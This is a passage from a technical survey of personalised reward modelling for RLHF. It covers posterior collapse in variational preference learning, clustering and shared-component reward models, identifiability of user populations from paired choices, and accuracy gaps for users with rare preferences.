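Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, re-examined VPL with newer language models and positive values of β. They found that it often led to *posterior collapse*, in which the encoder returns the same distribution for every user and the decoder stops using z, leaving a single reward model for everyone.

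Accuracy alone may not reveal a collapse, so the researchers also counted *active units*. A component of z is active if the encoder's mean for it varies across users by more than a small threshold. If no component is active, z does not distinguish between users.

The next table shows their results on UltraFeedback-P with Llama 3.2 3B and a β of 0.000003. The last row shows their own method, Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL).

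| Method | Four types: accuracy | Four types: active units | Two types: accuracy | Two types: active units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 57.07% | – | 62.25% | – |
| VPL | 57.03% | 0% | 62.37% | 88% |
| SPL | 61.56% | 82% | 63.28% | 93% |

With four user types, VPL had no active units at any of the three values of β that Kim and Kim tried, with either the 3-billion-parameter model or Llama 3.1 8B. With two types, most units were active at this β, but VPL was only 0.12 points more accurate than the single reward. Personalisation therefore requires active units, but they do not guarantee it, because the encoder may record differences between users that do not help predict their choices.

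The newer experiments used different language models and values of β from those of 2024, and larger datasets, with about 28,000 training samples per type. The newer dataset also probably includes many pairs on which the types agree, because the single reward scored 62 per cent with two types, and it could not have beaten 50 per cent if equally common types disagreed on every pair. The 57.03 per cent therefore doesn't show that the earlier figure of 61.49 was wrong, but it does show that VPL can fail on a similar task when its settings change.

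### Why collapse happens

The evidence lower bound itself can favour collapse. Suppose half of users prefer short answers, half prefer detailed ones, and everyone picks their preferred length 80 per cent of the time. A decoder that ignores z gives every choice a probability of one half, for a log probability of −0.69. A decoder that uses the user's type averages −0.50, a gain of 0.19 per choice. But a z that identifies the type carries 0.69 nats of information, so the average penalty is at least 0.69. If β is 1 and the penalty applies to each choice separately, the bound is higher when the decoder ignores z. If one penalty covers four choices, the gain rises to 0.77 and identifying the user's type becomes worthwhile.

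*Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that this imbalance causes collapse in *federated learning*, where each person's data stays on their own device. Each device holds few choices, so the penalty outweighs the benefit of better predictions.

The penalty can't fully explain the results of Kim and Kim. Their largest β was 0.00003, which would reduce the penalty in the example to about 0.00002. With two user types, VPL also collapsed at their smallest β but not at the middle one, whereas a stronger pull towards the prior would make collapse more likely as β increased.

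Kim and Kim suggest two other causes. People's choices are noisy and the texts are complicated, so z is unreliable early in training and the decoder learns to ignore it. The decoder also sees the full prompt and response, which already explain many choices. Once the decoder ignores z, a better z no longer improves the predictions, so only the penalty still affects the encoder, and even a weak penalty can pull its output to the prior. In the collapsed runs, the encoder's output contained some information at first and then drifted towards a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

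Koo and colleagues had the same problem with a small language model, Qwen2 0.5B, which already had strong preferences between responses. They removed those preferences in a random half of the training steps, so that the model had to rely on z to predict the choice.

### The swap test and the fix

Kim and Kim also devised a test for whether an encoder responds to preferences. They reverse every choice in a user's labelled pairs, which creates a fictitious user with the opposite tastes. A collapsed model's encoder returns the same output for both users. In a working model on the Pets data, the mean of z changed sign and the variance stayed about the same, because the mean encoded the direction of the user's preferences and the variance encoded how informative the pairs were.

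SPL trains the encoder to behave this way. It adds a loss to the training objective:

½ (1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)) + η × ½ (1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap))

Here μ is the encoder's mean, ℓ is the logarithm of its variance, cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and the constant η sets the weight of the second part of the loss. The loss is zero when the two means point in opposite directions and the two log-variances point in the same direction. A collapsed encoder can't bring the loss to zero, because it gives both users the same mean.

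The method also replaces the bell curve for z with a more flexible distribution that can have several peaks. It uses a *normalising flow*, a series of reversible steps that each shift and rescale z. The encoder supplies an extra vector c for the real user and c_swap for the fictitious one. Half their difference, (c − c_swap)/2, controls the shift, and half their sum controls the rescaling. Reversing the choices changes the sign of the difference but leaves the sum the same.

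Lastly, SPL changes the decoder. VPL concatenates z with the response's embedding, whereas SPL uses z to rescale and shift each component of that embedding, which gives z a more direct effect on the score.

The flow mattered most in tests that removed parts of the method. On the four-type data with Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy stayed near 57 per cent without the flow. With the flow alone, it reached 59.10 per cent, and adding either of the other two parts raised it to about 62 per cent. But with the smaller Llama model, removing only the swap loss lowered accuracy from 61.56 to 58.53 per cent.

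The improvement also depends on how many labelled pairs the encoder receives from the user. In the main experiments, it received up to eight, and SPL scored 4.5 points higher than the single reward. With only two to four, SPL scored 58.12 per cent and the single reward 56.94, a difference of 1.2 points.

### Results with real people

Tests on constructed user types don't show whether z can describe actual users. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, tested VPL on data from people who had compared chatbot responses in two public projects, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. They kept users with at least five labelled pairs and looked for questions on which reasonable people might disagree.

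With Llama 3.2 3B, VPL correctly predicted 56.69 per cent of choices on Chatbot Arena and 58.26 per cent on PRISM. An ordinary reward model with no information about the individual predicted 69.01 and 61.66 per cent. The ordinary model had the advantage of training on the full, unfiltered datasets, because it did not need several choices from each person. But developers face the same choice between using more data and modelling each individual. Half of the Chatbot Arena users had seven pairs or fewer, and for people like these, more data from everyone helped more than a vector for each individual.

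Surveys give the encoder more information about each person. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) combined VPL with the swap loss and trained it on American and British answers to the World Values Survey. Each person had answered about 130 questions on subjects such as religion, politics and trust. To check that z described the individual, the researchers replaced each person's vector with someone else's, which would have made no difference if the model had collapsed. Predictions of unseen answers were 8.7 percentage points more accurate with the person's own vector. On PrimeX, a smaller American survey of opinions and beliefs, swapping vectors had little effect for any method they tried.

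VISTA also chooses its questions one at a time, picking the one whose answer would most help to predict the person's other answers rather than the one whose answer would reveal most about z. These two rules can select different questions, because an answer may reveal a lot about a part of z that has no bearing on the task. On the World Values Survey, VISTA stopped after about 8 of 131 questions, with 94 per cent of the improvement that the full questionnaire would have given. The survey asks everyone about the same subjects in the same form, which makes the task easier than learning from whatever people happen to discuss with a chatbot.

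### The prior over z as an assumption about people

The prior over z and the decoder together define the population of users implied by the model, so a standard normal prior doesn't require people's tastes to follow a bell curve. For example, the decoder could map every negative value of z to a preference for short answers and every positive value to a preference for detail, in which case the population would consist of two equally common types. To see the implied population, one can draw values of z from the prior and check which choices the decoder predicts for each.

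The swap loss adds the more specific assumption that, before the flow reshapes the distribution, a user and their exact opposite are equally likely. It places their means at points on opposite sides of zero where a standard normal prior has equal density. This is reasonable for a preference between dogs and cats. But the opposite of a Pets user likes rabbits most and birds least, and nobody in the dataset does. In UltraFeedback-P, the opposite of someone who values helpful answers is someone who prefers unhelpful ones.

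Developers can learn the prior from data instead. Poddar and colleagues did this for their robot tasks by fitting the prior's mean and variance during training, and found that it improved performance and stability. Koo and colleagues build each user's prior from the posteriors of other users, giving more weight to similar people. If ten other users have equal weight, someone whose posterior matches one of theirs has a penalty of at most log 10, or 2.3, wherever that posterior lies. Under a standard normal prior, a mean at a distance of 5 from the centre adds 12.5 to the penalty. Koo and colleagues' prior therefore helps unusual people who resemble one of the other users, but someone who resembles none of them can still face a large penalty.

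In a test on HH-RLHF, half the users labelled pairs of responses for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. GPT-4o compared the responses of each trained model with those of a fixed baseline. With the standard normal prior, the win rate for helpfulness fell from 56 per cent for users in the training data to 49 per cent for unseen users. With the learned prior and an additional loss that separates the two groups, it fell only from 65 to 63 per cent. The test doesn't show how much the prior contributed to this improvement. The unseen users also came from the same two groups as the training users, so the prior already covered people like them.

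Setting β to zero, as in the 2024 experiments on UltraFeedback-P, removes the pull towards the prior, but VPL still makes an assumption about the population because its encoder and decoder learned from particular people. For each new user, VPL applies a function that worked for the training users instead of applying Bayes' rule afresh, and it isn't guaranteed to give a sensible posterior for a very different set of answers. Xu and colleagues reduce this problem by adjusting the encoder's estimate for 100 steps to fit the user's own answers, but they don't change the decoder that uses this estimate.

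The decoder's limits also affect what the variance of z means. Suppose each training user wanted the same length of answer on every topic, but a new user wants short answers about recipes and detailed ones about medicines. The decoder might have learned a single component z, where 1 means an 80 per cent chance of picking the detailed answer, −1 means a 20 per cent chance, and 0 means no preference. After the new user makes ten short choices and ten detailed ones, the exact posterior has a mean of 0, and its standard deviation has fallen from 1 to about 0.3. After 200 choices in the same proportions, the standard deviation is about 0.1. The low variance then indicates high confidence that this person doesn't care about length, although they care about it on every topic.

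A wide posterior would have indicated uncertainty about which value of z was right, but no value of z describes this person. Xu and colleagues distinguish the variance of the posterior from what they call coherence, which is how well someone's answers fit the patterns learned from the population. Low coherence can identify people with unusual profiles even when the variance is small. VISTA uses the variance to choose questions and decide when to stop asking them, but it personalises its responses using only the mean of z. The researchers suggest that future systems could use coherence to personalise less strongly, or to ask more questions of people the model represents poorly.

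## What do clusters and shared reward components assume about a new user?

Variational Preference Learning lets a neural network combine the user vector with a response in whatever way fits the training data, so it is hard to tell which preferences the model can represent. This is easier to tell with two simpler designs. One sorts users into K clusters and gives each cluster its own reward function. The other gives all users the same reward components and lets them differ only in how much weight they put on each.

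### Sorting users into clusters

MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024), an early example of clustering, learns several reward models, assigns each user wholly to one of them, and trains a single assistant to maximise the reward of the worst-served group. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) lets a user belong partly to several clusters. Its method, EM-DPO, trains a separate language model for each cluster directly on people's choices, without a reward model.

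Clustering has a circular problem. A developer can't fit a cluster's reward without knowing who belongs to it, and can't tell who belongs to it without knowing its reward. *Expectation-maximisation* (EM) starts from a guess and alternates between the two. It first calculates the probability that user u belongs to cluster k:

γ(u, k) = η(k) × P(u's choices | k) / Σⱼ η(j) × P(u's choices | j)

where η(k) is the cluster's current share of the population. This is Bayes' rule with clusters as the user types. EM then sets each η(k) to the average of γ(u, k) over all users, and refits each cluster's reward, counting every user's choices in proportion to γ.

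Suppose half the users pick the short answer in four comparisons out of five, and the other half in one out of five. EM starts with two equal clusters, the first picking the short answer 60 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent. A user who made four short choices then has a 77 per cent probability of belonging to the first cluster. Refitting raises that cluster's rate to 66 per cent, which raises the user's probability to 88 per cent in the next round. Eventually the rate settles at 79 per cent and the probability at 98 per cent. If both clusters had started at 50 per cent, every user would have belonged equally to both, and refitting would have changed nothing. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that EM is sensitive to its starting point, and they begin with the results of a simpler clustering method.

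The system applies the formula for γ to a new user's answers. It therefore makes the same assumption as the chat assistant with two types, except that it learned the types from data. The developer still chooses K, although some methods discussed later estimate it.

If the system doesn't know a user's cluster, it needs one response that is acceptable to every cluster. Suppose a plain style scores 10 with cluster A and 1 with cluster B, while a chatty style scores 3 with A and 2 with B. MaxMin-RLHF's rule selects the chatty style because its lowest score is higher. Chidambaram and colleagues minimise the largest *regret*, the gap between a cluster's score and the best score it could have had. The chatty style gives A a regret of 7 and the plain style gives B a regret of only 1, so their rule selects the plain style. Regret is better suited to paired choices, which reveal only the gaps between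 scores. Adding 5 to all of B's scores would fit B's choices equally well, but it would reverse MaxMin-RLHF's decision.

The evidence that clustering improves predictions is modest. On simulated users based on opinion polls in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, EM-DPO's accuracy averaged 73.5 per cent across the four countries, compared with 73.0 per cent for a single model. The researchers also matched each country to whichever cluster's model did best on that country's test data, so the experiment doesn't show whether the system could place a new user in the right cluster from their answers.

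### Weighted sums of shared components

Clusters suit people who resemble one group, but not someone whose tastes combine those of two groups. The alternative describes each user by K weights:

r(u, x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … + w_Kφ_K(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and each φ is a component, which is a scoring function that all users share. The weights are specific to user u. A user who puts all their weight on one component is equivalent to a member of a cluster.

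Developers usually learn the components and the weights together from many people's choices. A learned component need not match a familiar idea such as formality. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, point out that mixing the components together and adjusting the weights to compensate leaves every user's scores unchanged.

Their method, PReF, is closely related to the designs in *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), and Barreto and colleagues' (2025) work on "reward features". *PAL* calls its components prototypes, each representing a possible kind of preference, and represents a user as a weighted average of them.

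To fit a new user, LoRe keeps the components fixed and looks for the weights that make the user's choices most probable. It minimises

Σ log(1 + exp(−w · Δφ))

where Δφ lists the chosen response's component scores minus those of the rejected response. The system has only K numbers to estimate, so it needs far fewer answers than it would to train a reward model for one person.

In LoRe and PAL, the weights can't be negative and must add up to one. If every component scores the longer of two responses higher, these models can't represent a user who prefers the shorter one. PReF allows negative weights, so it can represent a person who dislikes what a component rewards. It also penalises large weights, which has the same effect as a normal prior centred on zero. When a user has given few answers, this pulls the estimate towards having no preference, whereas the shrinkage described earlier pulls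 it towards the average user.

PReF also chooses its questions by finding the pair of responses whose predicted score gap could be most wrong, given the remaining uncertainty about the user's weights, and generating responses to match. According to Shenfeld and colleagues, 10 to 20 questions are enough to determine a user's weights, and on simulated users five answers were enough for PReF to beat a standard reward model. In a test with real people, responses personalised with PReF beat GPT-4o's default responses 67 per cent of the time.

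### Distributions instead of single weights

A single set of weights doesn't show how reliable the estimate is. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, address this with a method called VRF. A neural network converts each of the user's choices into a normal distribution over positions in a "preference space", with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ². VRF multiplies these distributions to get one for the user:

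μ = Σ(μᵢ/σᵢ²) / Σ(1/σᵢ²), σ² = 1 / Σ(1/σᵢ²)

Each component also has a distribution in this space. The user's weight on a component is proportional to exp(−d²/τ), where d² is the squared distance between the two distributions and τ is a constant.

When the components give different score gaps for a pair of responses, VRF makes a less confident prediction. Suppose a user has equal weights on two components. One scores response A 3 points above B, and the other scores B 1 point above A. On average, A is ahead by 1 point, which would ordinarily give it a 73 per cent chance of being chosen. VRF lowers this to 65 per cent.

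These measures of uncertainty may not reveal a user outside the model. σ² doesn't depend on whether the answers agree. If each answer has the same variance, two answers with means of −1 and 1 produce the same σ² as two answers with means of 0. The weights depend only on differences between squared distances, so a user at squared distances of 101 and 102 from two components gets the same weights as one at 1 and 2.

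### Accuracy for seen and unseen users

Chen and colleagues tested PAL on summaries of Reddit posts, where one group of users preferred longer summaries and another preferred shorter ones. With two prototypes, PAL predicted 92.82 per cent of choices for users in the training data. For unseen users, it reached 91.63 per cent after ten answers from each. An earlier clustering method with five clusters scored 91.12 per cent for seen users but only 54.55 per cent for unseen ones. Good clusters therefore do little for a new user unless the system can tell which one the user belongs to.

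This was an easy test for PAL because the users differed only in preferred length. Lee and colleagues compared the methods on other data, using the small language model Qwen3-0.6B. The table shows the percentage of choices each method predicted correctly on PersonalLLM, a benchmark with simulated users, in the setting with the most diverse preferences.

| Method | Seen users | Unseen users |
|---|---|---|
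| Single reward model | 90.3 | 90.5 |
| VPL | 86.4 | 86.9 |
| PAL | 88.8 | 89.3 |
| LoRe | 89.4 | 88.6 |
| PReF | 94.4 | 81.1 |
| VRF | 95.6 | 95.1 |

For unseen users, the single reward model beat every personalised method except VRF. PReF did well on people whose weights it had learned in training, but scored 13 points lower on new people. This may be partly because PReF pulls a new user's weights towards zero, which gives the user no default preferences to start from. The result conflicts with the original experiments, where PReF succeeded after five answers, though those experiments used different data and models.

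The differences were smaller for the real people in PRISM. For unseen users, the single model scored 60.2 per cent, LoRe 59.7, PAL 60.8 and VRF 61.6. VRF's lead over PAL was largest, at 1.9 points, when the methods had only one answer from the new user.

VRF's accuracy for unseen users depends partly on its population prior, which has a peak at each component. When Lee and colleagues replaced this prior with a standard normal one, accuracy fell from 95.1 to 91.4 per cent on PersonalLLM and from 61.6 to 60.3 per cent on PRISM.

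### A user who only wants jokes

Suppose a system has learned two components, detail and formality, and each response scores 0 or 1 on each. In the training data, jokes nearly always appeared in informal responses. The formality component therefore predicted fairly well which responses people who like jokes would choose, and training produced no component for humour. A new user who cares only about humour sees five pairs and picks the funny response each time.

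| Pair | Funny response (chosen) | Serious response (rejected) | Detail gap | Formality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Informal, brief | Formal, brief | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | Informal, detailed | Formal, detailed | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | Informal, detailed | Formal, brief | +1 | −1 |
| 4 | Informal, brief | Formal, detailed | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | Formal, brief | Informal, brief | 0 | +1 |

If weights can be negative and there is no penalty, the best fit is 0 for detail and −1.39 for formality. Pairs 3 and 4 cancel out, so the system correctly infers that the user doesn't care about detail. The formality weight gives the informal response an 80 per cent chance of being chosen in every pair, which matches how often the user chose it, four times out of five.

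Now the user asks for a birthday message, and the system compares a joke written as a solemn legal notice with a friendly message that contains no joke. It gives the legal notice a 20 per cent chance of being chosen, although this user would always pick it. If both messages were formal and equally detailed, the joke would get a 50 per cent chance whatever the weights, because each component would score the two messages the same. An assistant trained on this reward would learn to write informally but wouldn't be rewarded for humour.

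More answers like these don't help. After 500 comparisons in the same proportions, the formality weight is still −1.39, but its standard error has fallen from 1.1 to 0.11. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves that fitting a Bradley–Terry model finds the member of the model family with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true choice probabilities. So the system has found the best description of the user that its components allow, much as Berk's theorem predicts for a list of types.

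PReF's method of choosing questions would not reveal the problem either. Comparing a formal joke with a serious response that is equally formal and detailed would isolate the user's interest in humour. But the two responses have identical component scores, so PReF assigns no uncertainty to the pair and gives it the lowest priority.

LoRe would make a different mistake with the same two components. Its weights can't be negative and must add up to one, so the best fit puts all the weight on detail. The system would then give longer answers to someone who doesn't care about length. In practice, LoRe might have learned an "informality" component from other users, which would bring back the original mistake.

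Adding a humour component would fix the example, since a positive weight on it would fit all five choices. To learn that component, the system needs training data in which humour and informality don't always occur together, including choices from people who respond to the difference.

### What paired choices leave undetermined

Even with a large dataset, we may not be able to tell what kinds of people produced it. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if no other value would give the data the same probabilities.

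Suppose half of all users want short answers and half want detailed ones, with equally strong preferences. If each person makes one choice, each length wins half the time, just as it would if nobody had a preference about length. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that this happens whenever a population is split into two equal groups with exactly opposite weights. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) also raises the possibility that disagreement comes from people who would have given another answer, such as "no difference", if the question had allowed it.

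The problem extends well beyond exact opposites. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies a population whose scores for a set of options follow a joint normal distribution. It proves that, for three or more options, infinitely many such distributions give the same probabilities for every choice between two options. These distributions differ in their correlations, which a system has to know to learn about someone from a few choices.

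A more restrictive model can make the population identifiable. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, assume exactly two user types, each following the Bradley–Terry model. They prove that the frequencies of paired choices among at least five options almost always determine both types' scores and their shares of the population. With five options, there are ten frequencies to determine nine unknowns (four relative scores for each type and one share), but with four options there are only six frequencies for seven unknowns.

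The words "almost always" exclude special cases such as the two equal and opposite groups. The proof also assumes that the frequencies are known exactly, and estimating them accurately enough could take an impractical amount of data if the population is close to one of these special cases.

A developer who wants only the population's average preference may not need to identify the types. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, prove that the majority's choice in each pair agrees with the average preference if people's differences from the average are symmetrical. In their tests with simulated people, a method based on this result disagreed with the population's true average preference on 8 per cent of pairs, compared with 12 per cent for standard RLHF. The differences are not symmetrical in the earlier Pell Grant example, where a small group benefits greatly and the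 majority loses a little. Even when they are symmetrical, the method does not identify what a particular new user wants.

### Three-way choices and repeated answers

Adding a third option can distinguish two opposed groups from a population with no preference. Suppose people choose between a short, a medium and a detailed answer. In one group, each step towards detail makes an answer a quarter as likely to be chosen, and in the other it makes an answer four times as likely. If the groups are equal in size, every choice between two of the answers splits 50/50, as it would if nobody had a preference. But when people choose among all three, only 19 per cent pick the medium answer, compared with 33 per cent in a population with no preference.

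Chidambaram and colleagues restate a general version of this result, which Fox and colleagues proved in 2012. With infinitely many users, one choice per person among at least three options can determine the whole distribution of weights. The theorem requires that

- each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features
- extreme weights are rare enough for the distribution's averages to determine its shape
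- the features of the options vary enough, including in small steps around zero
- people's weights are independent of the prompts and responses they see.

A survey can meet the last condition by assigning questions at random. Ordinary chatbot conversations usually don't meet it, because people write their own prompts, and those who prefer detailed answers may also ask different questions.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove a similar result for their normal model, in which three-way choices determine the average scores and their correlations, up to an arbitrary shift and scale. Full rankings can identify more types. According to *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021), rankings of six items are enough to identify two types in almost all cases, and rankings of eight items are enough for six types.

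Chidambaram and colleagues tested three-way choices on three simulated personalities, two of them exact opposites, with one choice from each user. EM-DPO's accuracy was higher with three-way choices than with paired ones for both opposites, rising from 51.5 to 58.4 per cent for one and from 55.0 to 58.4 per cent for the other. For the third personality, it fell from 65.1 to 63.4 per cent. A three-way choice can also carry more information than a paired one, which may account for some of the gain. Models trained with the users' true types scored between 71 and 77 per cent, so the types were still hard to learn even when the population was identifiable in principle.

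Asking the same person more than once also helps distinguish two groups with opposite preferences from a population with no preference. Suppose people in each group pick their preferred length 80 per cent of the time. If everyone answers the same question twice, a person gives the same answer both times with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if people have no preference. This works only if the system records which answers came from the same person, as PAL, LoRe, PReF and VRF do.

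Enough varied answers can also identify an individual's weights without any assumption about other people. Each pair gives one equation, in which the weighted sum of the component gaps equals the log odds that the person picks A over B. With K components, K suitable pairs determine the K weights. But solving the equations requires the person's exact odds for each pair, and a single answer indicates those only roughly. Chidambaram and colleagues add that the number of pairs needed grows with the number of features, which could be very large in a realistic reward model. Shared components reduce the number of weights, but they can leave something out, as in the example of the user with the jokes.

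### How diverse the training users must be

The training users also determine which components a system can learn. Suppose they all give detail twice as much weight as formality, though some have stronger preferences than others. From their choices, the system can learn only the combined score, 2 × detail + formality, and not how much of it comes from each component. It would need to separate the two to predict the choices of a new user who cares only about formality. It could do so if some training users weighted formality twice as heavily as detail.

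*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) turns this idea into a condition on the population. The users' weights must span every direction in which an error in the shared components could change the best response. Weights that vary in every direction are sufficient, since any change to the components would then change the reward for at least one user.

Kang studies a system that repeatedly refits its components and weights, and favours the responses it currently estimates to be best. Its regret in each round is the reward the user would lose by getting the system's top choice instead of their own. If the diversity condition holds, Kang proves that the total expected regret stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs. If the condition fails, the worst-case regret of any system in a broad class grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds. Kang also shows that,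 for data collected in advance, the number of choices needed to reach an expected regret of ε grows only with log(1/ε).

These results rely on the strong assumptions that there are finitely many users, that each person's reward is exactly a weighted sum of the shared components, and that the system's model family contains the true components. They also assume that, for every user and almost every prompt, the best response beats every alternative by at least a fixed margin. This margin assumption is hard to reconcile with the proof that regret grows without diversity, which uses two possible populations with nearly equal scores but different best responses. With a fixed margin, two populations whose scores are close enough must have the same best response.

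Kang's online simulation used one population of ten users that satisfied the diversity condition. Regret levelled off as predicted, but the experiment didn't test what happens when the condition fails.

The theorems also measure regret only for users in the population that supplied the data. Diverse training users help a new user if the new user's reward is a weighted sum of the same components. The reward of the user who wants jokes is not such a sum, so the system could be just as wrong about the formal joke no matter how many users with different tastes for detail and formality it trains on.

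## How unequal are the errors between common and rare preferences?

Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, tested Variational Preference Learning (VPL) on simulated users and found that it predicted 81 per cent of their choices overall, with 87 per cent for users with common preferences and 50 per cent for users with rare ones. Shrinkage towards the average should produce some gap of this kind, but its measured size depends heavily on how researchers define rare preferences.

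### Two definitions of a rare preference

Zhao and colleagues simulated two populations. The first uses Personal-LLM, a benchmark in which every question has eight candidate answers, each scored by ten existing reward models. A simulated user is a set of ten weights on those models, and prefers the answer with the highest weighted score. They drew the weights from a distribution that usually puts nearly all the weight on one model, so their 100 users amount to roughly ten types. Each user has 20 pairs of answers for training and 20 for testing, and each pair consists of the user's favourite and least favourite answers to a question.

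A user's *support rate* is the share of other users who would make the same choice, averaged over the user's pairs. With 20 pairs and 99 other users, each rate is based on 1,980 judgements. The 15 users with the lowest support rates form the minority.

The second population uses DSP, a dataset with five answers to each question, four in different styles and one ordinary. Zhao and colleagues created 500 users who each always prefer one kind of answer. Of these users, 60 per cent prefer the academic style, 25 per cent business, and 5 per cent each entertainment, literature and ordinary answers. Here the support rate is the share of users with the same preference, and the three 5 per cent types form the minority.

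"Rare" therefore means disagreeing with other people on Personal-LLM and belonging to a small type on DSP. Someone with a unique set of weights could still have a high support rate on Personal-LLM if their choices matched everyone else's.

The table shows the percentage of test choices that each method predicted. GPO uses an extra network to predict preferences from a few examples. P-RLHF learns an embedding for each user identifier. The next two methods modify P-RLHF by penalising differences between users or by giving minority users' choices more weight in training.

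| Method | Personal-LLM: minority | Personal-LLM: majority | DSP: minority | DSP: majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 56.67 | 87.88 | 31.47 | 78.76 |
| VPL | 50.33 | 86.71 | 30.91 | 77.18 |
| GPO | 34.00 | 88.82 | 33.73 | 78.22 |
| P-RLHF | 70.33 | 89.29 | 69.67 | 78.40 |
| P-RLHF with penalty | 71.33 | 90.06 | 69.13 | 78.98 |
| P-RLHF with reweighting | 73.33 | 90.12 | 72.73 | 76.38 |
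| PAFO | 75.00 | 91.06 | 74.47 | 78.72 |

VPL did slightly worse than the single reward model for both groups on both datasets. Its results on DSP are close enough to the single model's to be consistent with posterior collapse, although Zhao and colleagues don't report a test for it. On Personal-LLM, the 6-point difference between the two methods for minority users comes from only 19 of 300 test pairs, so it may be partly chance. The 36-point gap between VPL's minority and majority users is far too large to be due to chance.

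These gaps show what can happen in populations that the researchers designed to be unbalanced, but not how often real populations look like this. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) define a minority user more strictly, as someone who agrees with the majority vote less than half the time. On their version of Personal-LLM, with eight reward models as the users, agreement ranged from 33 to 93 per cent. They also found that the five people who had labelled the most Reddit summaries in the TL;DR dataset agreed with the majority vote 81 to 87 per cent of the time, so none of them was a minority user. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues' rule for Personal-LLM always labels the lowest 15 per cent a minority, even if everyone mostly agrees.

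### How accuracy can fall below chance

Random guessing would predict half of these choices correctly, so an accuracy of 31 per cent means the model is systematically wrong about minority users. This can happen because of the way DSP pairs its answers.

A reward model that ignores the user and learns only from everyone's pooled choices would rank academic answers first, because they win most often, then business answers, then the three rare kinds. Each test pair contains the user's preferred kind of answer and one of the other four, chosen at random. For a user who prefers literature, the alternative is academic or business half the time, and the model is always wrong. The rest of the time the alternative is another rare kind, and the model is right in half of those cases on average, so its accuracy for minority users is 25 per cent.

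The same model would be right every time for academic users and 75 per cent of the time for business users, or 93 per cent for the majority as a whole. If it also misread the styles in a third of pairs and had to guess, its accuracy would be 33 per cent for the minority and 78 per cent for the majority. The single reward model's measured accuracy is 31 per cent for the minority and 79 per cent for the majority.

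An assistant trained on such a reward would learn to avoid the answers that minority users want. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a user of the literature type asks for three things a person needs for a successful job hunt and prefers an answer in rhyme. P-RLHF scored that answer 3.77 points below a plainer alternative, which gives it a 2 per cent chance of being chosen under the Bradley–Terry formula. PAFO scored it 0.66 points above the alternative, which gives it a 66 per cent chance.

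### How PAFO works

PAFO (Pareto Fairness Optimization) starts with a personalised reward model that is trained on everyone's choices and mostly reflects the majority. It makes a copy of this model for each minority group and trains that copy further on the group's choices alone. It then combines the copies into one model through *distillation*, which trains a "student" model to reproduce the outputs of "teacher" models.

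The teacher for each training pair depends on the user's group. If a literature user's pair comes up, the literature specialist gives the probability that the user would choose each answer, and the student learns to match it. For a majority user, the original model is the teacher. The training loss is

α × (loss on the user's actual choices) + (1 − α) × (loss from disagreeing with the teacher)

where α sets the balance between the two. The student starts as a copy of one of the minority specialists.

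The specialists show that rare preferences are not especially hard to learn. On Personal-LLM, the minority specialist predicted 86.67 per cent of minority choices, close to the original model's 89.29 per cent for the majority, but it predicted only 74.47 per cent of majority choices. On DSP, specialising raised minority accuracy to 82.73 per cent and cut majority accuracy to 49.41 per cent. Much of the minority's original disadvantage therefore came from training one model mainly on other people's choices, not from noise in the minority's answers.

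PAFO's minority accuracy is 18 points higher than the single reward model's on Personal-LLM and 43 points higher on DSP. Most of this gain comes from P-RLHF, the method PAFO builds on, which scored 14 and 38 points above the single reward model. PAFO added about 5 points on each dataset, roughly a third of the gap between P-RLHF and the specialists.

Accuracy still depended on how common a user's preferences were. On Personal-LLM, when the support rate was 10 points higher, accuracy was about 7 points higher under VPL, 5 under P-RLHF and 4 under PAFO.

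### Costs and requirements

Zhao and colleagues aim for a *Pareto improvement*, in which at least one group gains and no group loses. PAFO meets this standard against P-RLHF, with majority accuracy 1.8 points higher on Personal-LLM and 0.3 points higher on DSP. On Personal-LLM, PAFO's majority accuracy was the highest of any method. On DSP, it was slightly lower than that of the single reward model (by 0.04 points) and P-RLHF with a penalty (by 0.26 points). But the results combine DSP's three minority types, so a loss for one of them might not be visible.

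Reweighting is a simpler alternative. It came within 1.7 points of PAFO for the minority on both Personal-LLM and DSP. The gap on Personal-LLM was five test pairs. On DSP, reweighting lowered majority accuracy by 2 points compared with P-RLHF.

The paper's theoretical argument for PAFO shows that each training step combines directions that would help the individual groups, plus an error term that must be small. This doesn't rule out losses for some groups. The proof also assumes that a specialist always favours the user's chosen answer at least as strongly as the student does, which may not be true of every pair.

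PAFO needs a group label for every training user, but not for users of the finished model. The simulations made these labels easy to obtain. Calculating a user's support rate on Personal-LLM requires knowing how all the other users would judge each of that user's pairs, whereas real chatbot users mostly judge different conversations.

PAFO also learns an embedding for each user identifier, and Zhao and colleagues tested it on new choices by the users who had supplied the training data. A new user would have no trained embedding, but the model might still learn something from their history, because PAFO also includes examples of answers the user has liked in its input.

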